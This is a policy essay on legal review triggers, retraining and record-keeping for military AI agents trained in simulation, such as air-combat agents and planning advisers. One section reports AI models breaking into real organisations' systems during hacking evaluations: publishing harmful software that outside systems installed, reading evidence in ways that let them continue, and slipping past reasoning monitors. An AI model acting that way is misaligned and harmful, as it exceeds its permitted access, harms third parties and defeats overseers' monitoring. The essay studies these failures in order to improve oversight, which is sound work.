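Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance. The National Institutes of Health was still working on implementation as of its 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous research continues.

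Weapons reviewers could borrow the idea of acting when a use is planned. Under a similar rule, researchers could train wargaming agents and simulated dogfighters freely, but a team that asked for money to install one in an armed aircraft would first have to declare it. The duty would fall on the team, so reviewers would not have to discover for themselves that it had copied an agent from another office. Occasional audits would also discourage teams from describing everything as a training aid.

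The physical step offers less protection for software than for biology. Someone with a computer design for an organism still needs a laboratory and skill to make the organism. A trained policy is already working software, which engineers can quickly install in an aircraft like the Gripen E. Reviewers who waited for a plan to install it might get little warning.

The US government can refuse to fund work that makes organisms more dangerous, but a weapons laboratory's purpose is often to make something more dangerous to an enemy.

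Secrecy does not rule out public reporting. The independent biology body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that would compromise national security. The Pentagon could publish a similar report on its senior reviews.

### Checking that a simulation is isolated

Rules that exempt simulated work assume that it cannot affect anything outside the simulator. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which this assumption failed because Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth case.

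In all four cases, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The environments came from an outside company, and the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute was different because testers there had deliberately given the model internet access.

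The models responded differently to the real internet. One internal research model eventually realised its surroundings were real and stopped its attack, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly stating that everything was simulated. When Anthropic reran that case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

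In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue the task. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has given the research organisation METR wide access for an independent investigation.

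Anthropic found the first three cases only by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some tests that also had internet access, so the fourth case, from January, was not discovered until August. A later search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also tried new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

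An air-combat agent that can only move a rudder and a throttle could not do anything like this. The danger is greater for planning agents built on language models, especially if they have access to live military networks, and for tests that connect a simulator to real equipment. A team that wants an exemption for simulated work should have to show that its simulator is isolated. Someone outside the team could try to reach other systems from inside the simulator before training starts, and again whenever engineers change the network. This test would be quick and would not reveal anything secret about the agent.

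## When a review should be triggered

A trigger is an event that makes a review compulsory. Under Directive 3000.09, formal development and fielding each trigger a senior review. Article 36 requires review much earlier, from the "study" of a new weapon. Governments could also borrow triggers from civilian rules, such as a first test outside the simulator or the use of a set amount of computing power. Whichever trigger they choose, they must also decide which retrained versions need another review, because a team can produce a new version overnight.

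### Seven possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a team could avoid it | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of research | Reward functions and simulators while they are easy to change | Private work that no government has examined | Call the project general research or a training aid | Lawand and Buchan, for states bound by Article 36 |
| First use of real weapon or threat data | The move from a generic game to a particular weapon or enemy | Agents trained on public or invented data | Train on close approximations and add the real data last | No clear advocate |
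| Performance threshold | Skilled agents, whatever their stated purpose | Mediocre agents with dangerous habits | Skip the test, or stop just short of the mark | Delaney and colleagues, for civilian models |
| Computing threshold | Very large models, including those behind some planning tools | Nearly all air-combat agents | Adapt a model that somebody else has trained | EU and California rules, for civilian models |
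| Transfer to hardware | Versions about to use real sensors and controls | Planning advisers that stay on an office computer | Describe the test rig as part of the simulator | EU and California rules, for civilian products |
| Formal development | Weapons with a design, a budget and a planned use | Research, and quick updates to existing aircraft | Never hold a design review, or declare that an operator will select the targets | Directive 3000.09 and the Senate committee's draft |
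| Fielding | Weapons that reach operational use by any route | The chance to correct a design cheaply | Keep calling the deployment an experiment | Directive 3000.09 |

Only the last column shows what people have proposed or enacted. The rest of the table is inference, because nobody seems to have compared these triggers for agents developed in simulation.

A trigger based on real data has a practical advantage because access to some of that data, such as classified files on an enemy missile, is already controlled. A government could make a review a condition of using those files. But a rule about secret data would not have covered Lockheed's contest agent, which learned to dogfight on an open-source model of the F-16.

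A performance threshold, such as beating a trained pilot, would have triggered a review of Heron's contest winner 28 months before AI agents first flew the X-62A. But performance is a poor guide to legal risk. An agent that fired at any aircraft might lose most of its dogfights and never reach the threshold.

An outsider can observe the transfer to hardware more easily than the start of research, and far fewer versions reach that stage. The rule would have to specify what counts as hardware. Lawyers and testers get some time before the first flight if it means the flight computer on a laboratory bench, but they may get almost none if it means the aircraft.

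Another weakness of basing senior review on how a weapon is supposed to work is that an error in the programme's own description may come to light only after the weapon has been used. For example, Just Security recounts that STM, the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya described drones of this type pursuing retreating forces without a data link. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes.

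### Why a computing threshold misses small agents

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its provider. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. These thresholds were not designed for weapons, but they illustrate what would happen if a defence ministry used a similar one to trigger weapons reviews.

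A common estimate of the computing needed to train a neural network is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training steps

The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter to calculate the network's output and four to work out how to adjust the network. Heron's agent probably trained for 4 billion steps, and 1 million parameters is a plausible size for an agent that takes a short list of numbers as input. With those figures, training would take 6 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10⁹, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶, operations. The EU's threshold is about 400 million times higher.

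The estimate assumes that the team trains one network and uses each step once, and it leaves out the simulator's own calculations. Lockheed, for example, trained a second network and reused stored experience. Allowing for five networks of the same size and 100 uses of each step multiplies the total by 500, to 1.2 × 10¹⁹, which is still less than 1/800,000 of the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would not help much. A graphics card that sustained 10 trillion operations a second could do the original 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations in 40 minutes, although running the simulator would take longer. A limit of 10¹⁶ would cover the agent, but also networks that a student could train on a laptop in an afternoon.

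A computing threshold makes more sense for planning advisers built on large language models. But it would apply most naturally to the civilian company that trained the underlying model. The military team that adapted the model to recommend targets might use very little computing.

### An invented programme

The work each trigger would create depends on whether it applies once per project or to every version. In a hypothetical programme, an air force laboratory trains an air-combat agent for a year. The laboratory completes 20 training runs a week, or 1,040 in total, and saves 50 versions of the agent from each run, or 52,000 in total. It tries 12 of these versions on a flight computer, flies three and fields one.

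The count also assumes that the team starts using classified data on an enemy missile halfway through the year and that one saved version in ten passes the performance test.

| Trigger | Reviews if it applies once per project | Reviews if it applies every time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of research | 1 | 1,040 for runs, or 52,000 for versions |
| First use of real weapon or threat data | 1 | 520 for runs |
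| Performance threshold | 1 | 5,200 for versions |
| Computing threshold of 10²⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer to hardware | 1 | 12, or 3 if only flights count |
| Formal development | 1 | 1 |
| Fielding | 1 | 1 |

Reviewing all 52,000 versions for an hour each would keep about 29 people busy for a year, so the worry that early review would overwhelm officials is justified if they have to review each version. The worry is much weaker if they review the project instead, because one review of the reward function, the simulator and the training opponents takes about as long whether the team later saves ten versions or 52,000.

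A single early review goes out of date. If the team adds a new kind of target in week 30, a legal opinion from week 1 will not cover it. Early in a programme, lawyers should therefore review the project again whenever its purpose, targets or scoring change in a way that matters legally. Once versions start to reach hardware, there are few enough for lawyers to review each one.

The computing threshold would trigger no reviews. All 1,040 runs of the agent in the calculation above would use a total of about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold.

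### When retraining needs another review

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed an enemy who put tyres on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognised them. The obvious answer is to update the software. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough use this case to ask when such an update needs a new legal review. They think forces may need to make such updates "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months".

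Fixing a problem in a weapon can justify another review because the fix can create a different problem. In a hypothetical example, retraining raises the share of disguised tanks the weapon recognises from 20% to 90%, but also raises the share of civilian vehicles it mistakes for tanks from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the weapon examines 5,000 civilian vehicles, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.5 to 5. The weapon's mission and intended targets have not changed, so a reviewer who checked only those would miss the increase.

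An enemy could also exploit the update. Buchan describes "evasion attacks", in which somebody alters an object's appearance to mislead an AI system, for example so that it mistakes a school bus for a military transport. A weapon that has learned to accept oddly shaped tanks may be easier to fool in this way.

Existing rules would treat the tyre update differently:

- Belgium reviews a weapon already in its arsenal if a modification alters its function, according to a legal adviser quoted on an ICRC blog. A weapon that found tanks before and still finds tanks might not qualify.
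- The United Kingdom promises further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability, which would include the update.
- Buchan requires a material change. A tenfold rise in mistakes about civilians should count, but somebody has to measure it first.
- US Army policy requires a new legal opinion if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The use is the same here, so the answer turns on the effects.

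An American autonomous weapon could also require senior review if the enemy adopts countermeasures that "substantially differ" from those its approval covered, because such a change can take the weapon outside that approval. Tyres on a tank are a countermeasure, but it is unclear whether they differ substantially from, say, the camouflage nets that officials had in mind.

The Department of Defense has a more technical rule for testing after a weapon's initial operational tests. The testing office can require extra tests for each new or revised "operating state", and a change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole system again. This suits conventional software, in which engineers might add a new search mode. But a retrained network could classify vehicles differently in every mode without any change to the modes themselves, so the rule might not trigger new tests.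 The general duty to check that changes haven't degraded safety features would still apply.

A weapon may need a new review even if nobody has modified it. Buchan argues that a state must review its weapons again when its legal obligations change. If a treaty on autonomous weapons ever came into force, each party would have to review its existing autonomous weapons again.

### Weapons that learn in use

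The problem is most serious for systems that keep learning after activation. ICRC (2019) warned that deploying such a weapon would, in effect, invalidate any legal review done beforehand. Reviews are already more frequent for software because engineers can modify it easily, and these weapons would also modify themselves.

One proposal in the legal literature is to review the weapon's present behaviour and anything it might reasonably learn before the next review. A weapon would be allowed to learn to aim ahead of a moving target, for example, because that only makes it better at something lawyers have already approved. It would not be allowed to learn to fire closer to civilians than the review assumed, even if that made a hit more likely. This works only if engineers can enforce the limit and reviewers can predict what the weapon might learn, and both are doubtful for a large neural network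 in combat.

*Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) treats restrictions on use as the remedy when a weapon cannot comply predictably and reliably with humanitarian law. The simplest such restriction a state could impose is a ban on any learning during operations.

Agents developed in simulation can comply with that fairly easily, because the team fixes a version's parameters before installing it, so lawyers and testers can examine exactly what will fly. But if a squadron sends back recordings every evening and receives a retrained version every morning, the weapon is still learning from combat, only more slowly. Someone can check each version before it is used, but this helps little if nobody has time to do it.

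### Copeland's proposals

Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, has the most developed scheme for reviewing autonomous weapons over time. In *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, he concludes that the traditional review is insufficient because it does not consider in detail the rules on using force.

He would therefore add a "functional review". The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024) describes what this could involve. Reviewers identify each function that targeting law regulates, such as telling soldiers from civilians, and decide what standard the weapon must meet. They then test the function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, assess the legal risks and decide how much human control is necessary. The weapon may pass in one setting and fail in another.

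Copeland also divides the process into three stages. In the informative stage, lawyers tell designers what the law requires. In the determinative stage, before anyone uses the weapon in armed conflict, a decision is made on whether it is lawful. In the governance stage, the weapon is monitored in service. The Australian Defence Force added the functional step to its internal guide, and in March 2024 Copeland expected a trial of 12 to 24 months.

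If a weapon is reviewed function by function, lawyers might have to repeat only the part of the review affected by retraining. The tyre update changes how the weapon recognises vehicles but presumably not how it estimates blast damage. How much of the review they can skip depends on the software. If one network handles several functions, new training on tanks can alter parameters that all of them use, and testers would have to check every function again. A design that keeps functions in separate networks would be quicker to review.

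Copeland and Buchan disagree less than their labels suggest. Buchan would wait for a material change before triggering a review, but a state cannot know that a change is material unless somebody is monitoring the system, and much of Copeland's governance stage consists of such monitoring. They mainly disagree over whether the treaty requires it.

### Updates within days

McKee and Colclough argue for speed by citing the war in Ukraine, where each side responds quickly to the other's innovations. One office, the National Security Law Division, conducts the US Army's legal reviews of weapons, and they call this a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with changes on the battlefield. While a unit waited for approval of the tyre update, its weapons would be unable to detect the enemy's tanks.

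One proposal is for lawyers in the field to write preliminary reviews and send them up for final approval. Another is for headquarters to review a base system once and let legal staff in the theatre of war check modifications to it. A third is for the central office to set up a faster review board that uses AI to sort the requests.

The second remedy seems the most useful for retrained agents, since most updates will alter something that headquarters has already examined. Buchan accepts that commanders and their legal advisers can conduct reviews, but doubts that they will always understand AI well enough or have access to people who do. A theatre lawyer can read a test report overnight but probably can't tell whether the test was any good. Another weakness is that the lawyer works for a commander who wants the update.

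Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, warns developers that every update could become a "hold point" at which delivery stops while lawyers work. It recommends logging the changes between releases so that a state can repeat its review quickly. The post is partly an advertisement for early legal advice, but the recommendation is sound. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, compare acquiring some military AI to buying a service rather than a product. They want states to build legal reviews into faster procurement instead of leaving them until last, because the process no longer has a clear end.

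### Approving a range of changes in advance

One compromise is to approve a range of changes in advance, as US regulators already do for some medical devices. For the tank-hunting weapon, the original approval could allow retraining on new disguises for the same types of tank, as long as the new version mistook civilian vehicles for tanks no more often than an agreed rate. If that rate were one in 5,000, the update in the earlier example would fail, and the team would have to retrain the weapon again or ask for a full review.

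Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass by luck. Suppose each such version has a 5% chance of passing the agreed test. If a team submits 20 of them and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A laboratory that completes 20 runs a week could face that risk within a week, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

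Testers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or by keeping a second set of scenarios that they use only on the version about to enter service. They would also need to update the scenarios as the enemy changed tactics, because a test written before anyone put tyres on tanks doesn't measure how well the weapon copes with such tanks. Advance approval therefore saves legal work but adds to the work of testers, and the Pentagon has been cutting the number of testers.

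### A tiered scheme

A government could use several triggers, asking for a short notice when a project starts, a legal check when a version first moves to hardware, and a full review before formal development and again before fielding. This combination is an inference from the comparison above, not an established proposal, but most of its parts have precedents.

The notice could borrow from *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025), which proposes a public international database with four entries for each autonomous capability: what it is, its intended use, the programming techniques it relies on and its known risks. Developers would keep a longer and probably confidential version for each system. Four similar entries, plus a line on what the simulator leaves out, would fit on a page or two. The team would send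 a new notice if the agent's purpose changed, for instance if an agent built as a practice opponent were to be used as a planning adviser.

In a state bound by Article 36, a lawyer would have to reply to the notice, if only briefly. The United States could treat the notice as a matter of internal policy.

The hardware check resembles McKee and Colclough's suggestion that a brigade's lawyer draft a review during experiments and headquarters complete it after acquisition. It would cover which targeting functions the agent performs, what could go wrong in the planned tests and what a later review must settle. The invented programme would need at most 12 checks a year. At three working days each, they would take up to 36 days, or fewer if one check covered several similar versions. With one notice and two full reviews, the total would be at most 15, compared with 52,000 under a rule that covered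 every saved version.

For Air Combat Evolution, the scheme would have required a notice around 2019 and a legal check before the flights of December 2022. The check would probably have changed little, given the precautions on those flights. It would matter more for agents like Saab's, which may enter service soon after their first flights, because it might then be the last review early enough for the design to be changed.

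Planning advisers are the largest gap. A tool like AGAMOTTO can go from experiment to real use on the same gaming computer, so it would never reach the hardware check. For such tools, the equivalent event would be a unit's first use of the software to plan a real operation. That is harder to observe than a flight test, and a busy staff officer may not think of opening a program as something to report.

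Privately funded work is another gap. A ministry could require a company, as a condition of the first contract, to submit a notice covering any training it had already given the agent. Reviewers would then at least have the information before the government had spent much.

The notices could do harm if people treated them as clearance. A programme manager under pressure might tell senior officials that lawyers had "seen" the agent two years earlier, when the lawyers had seen only a page about a simulator. Each reply should therefore state that it is not an approval. Reviewers would also need enough staff to read the notices and follow up a few of them, or laboratories would soon start sending the same page every time.

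## What records of simulated development should be kept

If a project begins with a one-page notice, most of the scrutiny happens later, when reviewers can reconstruct only what the developers saved. Records matter even if early work needs no approval, because nobody outside the team saw that work as it happened.

The finished network cannot replace those records. Lockheed's contest agent flew without the reward formulas used to train it, and a reviewer could not reliably infer them from its behaviour, because different formulas can produce the same tactics. For instance, doubling every reward and penalty generally leaves the best strategy unchanged. Tests cannot replace the records either. In its guidebook on testing AI, the Department of Defense (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs depend in complex ways on the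 training data.

Old records can also reveal problems that nobody suspected at the time. Anthropic searched stored test records and learned that its models had broken into real organisations' systems, in one case about seven months earlier.

### Duties that begin with design

The "traceable" principle in Directive 3000.09 requires the Department of Defense to develop AI so that relevant personnel understand the technology and how engineers built it, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Like the other AI principles, this one applies from the start of design, but the directive doesn't list the documents to keep or define "relevant personnel". A team might therefore keep only a set of slides, rather than a thorough archive, and still claim to comply.

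The United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is not legally binding, but more than 50 governments have endorsed it. Endorsing states make a similar commitment to use methods and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so these states should document a planning adviser like AGAMOTTO.

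The most detailed early duty concerns the simulator. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) applies to simulations that support the department's processes or products, including those that others develop or run on its behalf, and it contains no exemption for research. For each simulator, somebody must record:

- its version and intended use
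- who checked it, when, and against what criteria
- the sources and dates of the data
- its limitations and assumptions
- who approved it for that use

The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a simulator represents foreign forces accurately, which matters for any agent trained against a model of an enemy aircraft.

On a plain reading, these rules cover a simulator that a Pentagon laboratory uses to train a combat agent. They also let the department match the effort to the risk, so a research manager could argue that an experiment needs very little effort. Even complete simulator records would describe only the world in which the agent trained, not what the team rewarded it for.

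### Duties that begin later

The Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense) has had a newer rule in force since 8 September. Its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) requires software teams to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) explains that the instruction includes procedures for developing software with AI assistance. The rule is therefore less relevant than it sounds, because a team would record which coding assistant helped to write its simulator, but not necessarily how it trained the combat agent. Read literally, the clause might also cover practice opponents, since developers use them to test an agent.

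The instruction exempts software developed with research and prototyping money until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Air Combat Evolution would presumably have been exempt. When the exemption ends, the new programme office may need records that the instruction did not require the original team to keep.

The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), comes closest to describing a useful set of records. It requires test plans to explain when, how and how often developers train a model, and to trace changes through its version history. Testers also need short documents called model cards and data cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its test results and where its data came from. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, but the same approach would work if the simulator, scenarios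 and opponents replaced the dataset. A Pentagon checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, includes a question about linking each model version to its test results.

The written record that must accompany an exemption from senior review concerns the weapon's intended use and need not mention training.

Besides its incident database, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association. Much of this resembles Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly's bill calls for records good enough to let reviewers judge an engagement afterwards, and its reportable incidents include cases in which a system selected the wrong target but nobody fired. An investigator could learn from such records what an agent detected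 and did. Explaining why the agent did it is harder, because a neural network's "decision logic" is spread across its parameters, and the best clues may lie in the training history.

Kelly models the incident database on aviation safety reporting. Conn and colleagues also draw on aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through the aircraft's whole life because the original failure may have happened years before the crash. Investigating a combat agent in the same way would often mean examining its development in the simulator.

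### A minimum file

Even together, these rules do not guarantee a record of how a combat agent learned to fight. The file proposed below would fill that gap with as little documentation as possible.

| What to save | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|
| Simulator version and validation evidence | Could the simulator have revealed this fault? |
| Scenarios and threat models | Which situations and enemies has the agent never met? |
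| Reward function, with each change and its reason | What did the team want, and what did it actually reward? |
| Training settings, including random seeds, software and hardware | Could another team repeat the run? |
| Ancestry of each version, including its training opponents | Which other versions might have the same fault? |
| Discarded versions and why the team dropped them | Had the team seen the problem before? |
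| Test results, including failures | When did the behaviour change? |
| Names of the people who made the main decisions | Who accepted the risk, and whom can the reviewer ask? |
| Any transfer to another use | Do the original assumptions still hold? |

Training software can save most of these records automatically, but people have to write down the decisions and the reasons for them, much as medical device makers do in their design files.

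The record of an agent's ancestry should include its opponents, because an agent in self-play learns from whatever it fights. If one version attacks recklessly, the versions that train against it may learn to expect reckless enemies, even though they inherit none of its parameters. The record should also include discarded versions, because a reviewer who sees only the version that passed a test cannot tell how many others failed it first.

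### A sample entry

In this invented example, a laboratory trains an agent to control four uncrewed fighters against four enemy aircraft. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy aircraft it destroys and loses a fixed number of points for each of its own fighters that is destroyed. The entry records the last version saved from training run 412.

| Field | Entry for version 412-50 |
|---|---|
| Parent | Version 398-50 |
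| Simulator | Release 7.3, with an enemy missile model that nobody has checked against live data |
| Scenarios | Four against four, no civilian aircraft, all friendly aircraft uncrewed |
| Reward change | Penalty for losing an aircraft cut from 1.0 to 0.6 |
| Reason | In 38% of fights the agent stayed out of range and never fired |
| Expected effect | More attacks, with no more than 1.0 aircraft lost per fight |
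| Training settings | As for the parent, with a new random seed |
| Results over 1,000 fights | Enemy aircraft destroyed per fight rose from 1.9 to 2.6, own losses from 0.8 to 1.5, and fights without a shot fell from 38% to 9% |
| Discarded version | 405-50, with a penalty of 0.8, which still never fired in 31% of fights |
| Decision | The lead engineer, named in the file, accepted the losses because the aircraft are cheap and uncrewed, and asked for a new decision before any use with crewed aircraft |
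| Transfers | None |

The new version destroys 0.7 more enemy aircraft per fight than its parent and loses 0.7 more of its own. The average score rose from 1.9 − (1.0 × 0.8) = 1.1 to 2.6 − (0.6 × 1.5) = 1.7 only because the new formula gives losses less weight. Under the old formula, the new version would score 2.6 − 1.5 = 1.1, the same as its parent.

An example shows why the agent changed its behaviour. Under the old formula, an attack with a 35% chance of destroying an enemy and a 50% chance of losing an aircraft had an expected value of 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, so the agent learned to avoid it. The new formula multiplies the loss by 0.6, which raises the value to 0.35 − (0.6 × 0.50) = 0.05, so the agent learned to attack.

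Two years later, another office adapts a descendant, version 903-50, to plan missions for crewed fighters. Staff notice that its plans lose too many aircraft and ask for a review. The reviewer could trace the problem in five steps:

1. The file lists 30 ancestors of version 903-50, from oldest to newest.
2. The reviewer runs the middle one through a fixed set of fights, then halves the remaining list according to the result. If the oldest version was sound and losses jumped only once, five such tests are enough to find version 412-50.
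3. Its entry gives the reward change, the reason and the engineer's condition about crewed aircraft.
4. The list of transfers contains no mention of the planning office, which had copied the agent without asking for a new decision.
5. The reviewer then checks every other version that descended from 412-50 or trained against it.

The original decision was reasonable for cheap uncrewed aircraft, and the mistake was made at the transfer. A reviewer with only the final network could have measured the losses, but might have blamed the simulator or the training algorithm and would not have known which other agents to check.

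### Cost

Saving the versions themselves costs very little. The invented programme's 52,000 versions, at 1 million parameters each and 4 bytes per parameter, take up

52,000 × 1,000,000 × 4 bytes = 208 gigabytes,

which fits on an ordinary laptop. Resuming training from any version would also require the second network and the training software's internal state. Even if these multiplied the total by ten, it would be about 2 terabytes.

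Interaction logs, which record what the agent observed and did at every step, are much larger. If an agent that flies one aircraft produces 25 numbers per step, at four bytes each, a step takes 100 bytes. With 4 billion steps in each of 1,040 training runs, the full logs would fill about 416 terabytes, or 2,000 times the size of the versions. A weapons programme could afford to store that, but few people would look at most of it.

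It is safer to record test fights in full and discard most training logs than to save only the random seeds and rerun the training when somebody needs the logs. Saving only the seeds would take less storage, but Lockheed's trouble with a different graphics processor suggests that a rerun may fail. A fight of 15,000 steps takes 1.5 megabytes, so 100 recorded fights for each of the 12 versions that reach a flight computer would need less than 2 gigabytes.

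Staff time is also manageable if people write records only when something changes. Recording a hundred changes a year to rewards or scenarios, at 20 minutes each, would take about 33 hours.

### Secrecy and ownership

Secrecy is a more serious objection. An enemy who stole the complete file could train an opponent against the exact version in service and learn what the developers believed about enemy missiles. Deleting old records would reduce this danger only slightly, because developers would still need the current simulator, reward function and network. Splitting the file would help more. Developers could store the entries separately from the networks and leave classified threat models where they are, recording only each model's name and version number in the file.

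A contractor may object that its simulator and reward formulas are trade secrets, and the government will often have no right to see them unless the contract provides one. The AI testing manual already tells testers to seek such a right. The Department of War's software instruction secures access to contractors' performance metrics and the underlying data, but these measure things like how well a company delivers software.

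A company would give up less by granting a right to inspect the file than by handing over ownership. Contracts should also require an independent custodian to hold a copy, because companies fail or are sold. For example, Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021, a year after Heron won the AlphaDogfight Trials. Work that a company did before its first contract will remain a weak point, since the government can ask only for what the company happened to keep.

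### Paperwork without insight

The hardest objection to answer is that even a complete file may explain nothing. Engineers in a hurry will give "improved performance" as the reason for every change, and nobody will read a thousand entries. A reward function also shows only part of what a network learned.

The entries would be more useful if they included a prediction made before each run. In the sample, the team expected at most 1.0 losses per fight and got 1.5. Someone should ask about that difference the same week, and software could flag it without anyone reading the whole file.

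Reviewers can also check whether a file works by picking entries at random and asking the team to reload each version and repeat its tests. If a tenth of the entries are unusable, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them. The repeated results should agree statistically with the recorded ones, though individual fights may end differently on different hardware.

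### Access, retention and tampering

Legal reviewers, testers, accident investigators and the staff who support senior reviews should be able to read the whole file without the developers' permission. Conn and colleagues want everyone responsible for a system to know how its autonomous functions work. That rule is too broad for a file full of classified threat models, but operators could receive a summary of what the simulator left out and the conditions attached to each decision. The planning office in the example needed only one sentence about crewed aircraft.

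Existing rules set retention periods for parts of the file. The Federal Records Act governs how agencies keep and dispose of simulator documents. When simulated results replace live data in operational or live-fire tests, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires the programme manager to keep live test data for the life of the programme.

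An agent can outlast the programme that developed it. Air Combat Evolution has ended, but companies that took part are still building combat agents. The retention period should therefore run until the last agent derived from the original leaves service, and for some years afterwards, because investigations into deaths in war can start late. Large logs from versions that were never built on could be deleted much sooner. Somebody should also check each year that the saved simulator still runs, since old software often stops working on new machines.

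To guard against tampering, the training software could give each entry a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry would then change every later hash. If the laboratory sent its latest hash to an outside office each week, that office could detect changes to earlier entries without seeing anything secret. The software instruction already requires a verifiable record of origin and custody for the software it covers, though not during exempt research.

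A hash cannot show that an entry was true when written, or that the team recorded every run. Reviewers can look for missing runs by comparing the file with the computers' usage logs. If the logs show 9,000 hours of training and the entries cover only 7,000, the team should have to explain the other 2,000.
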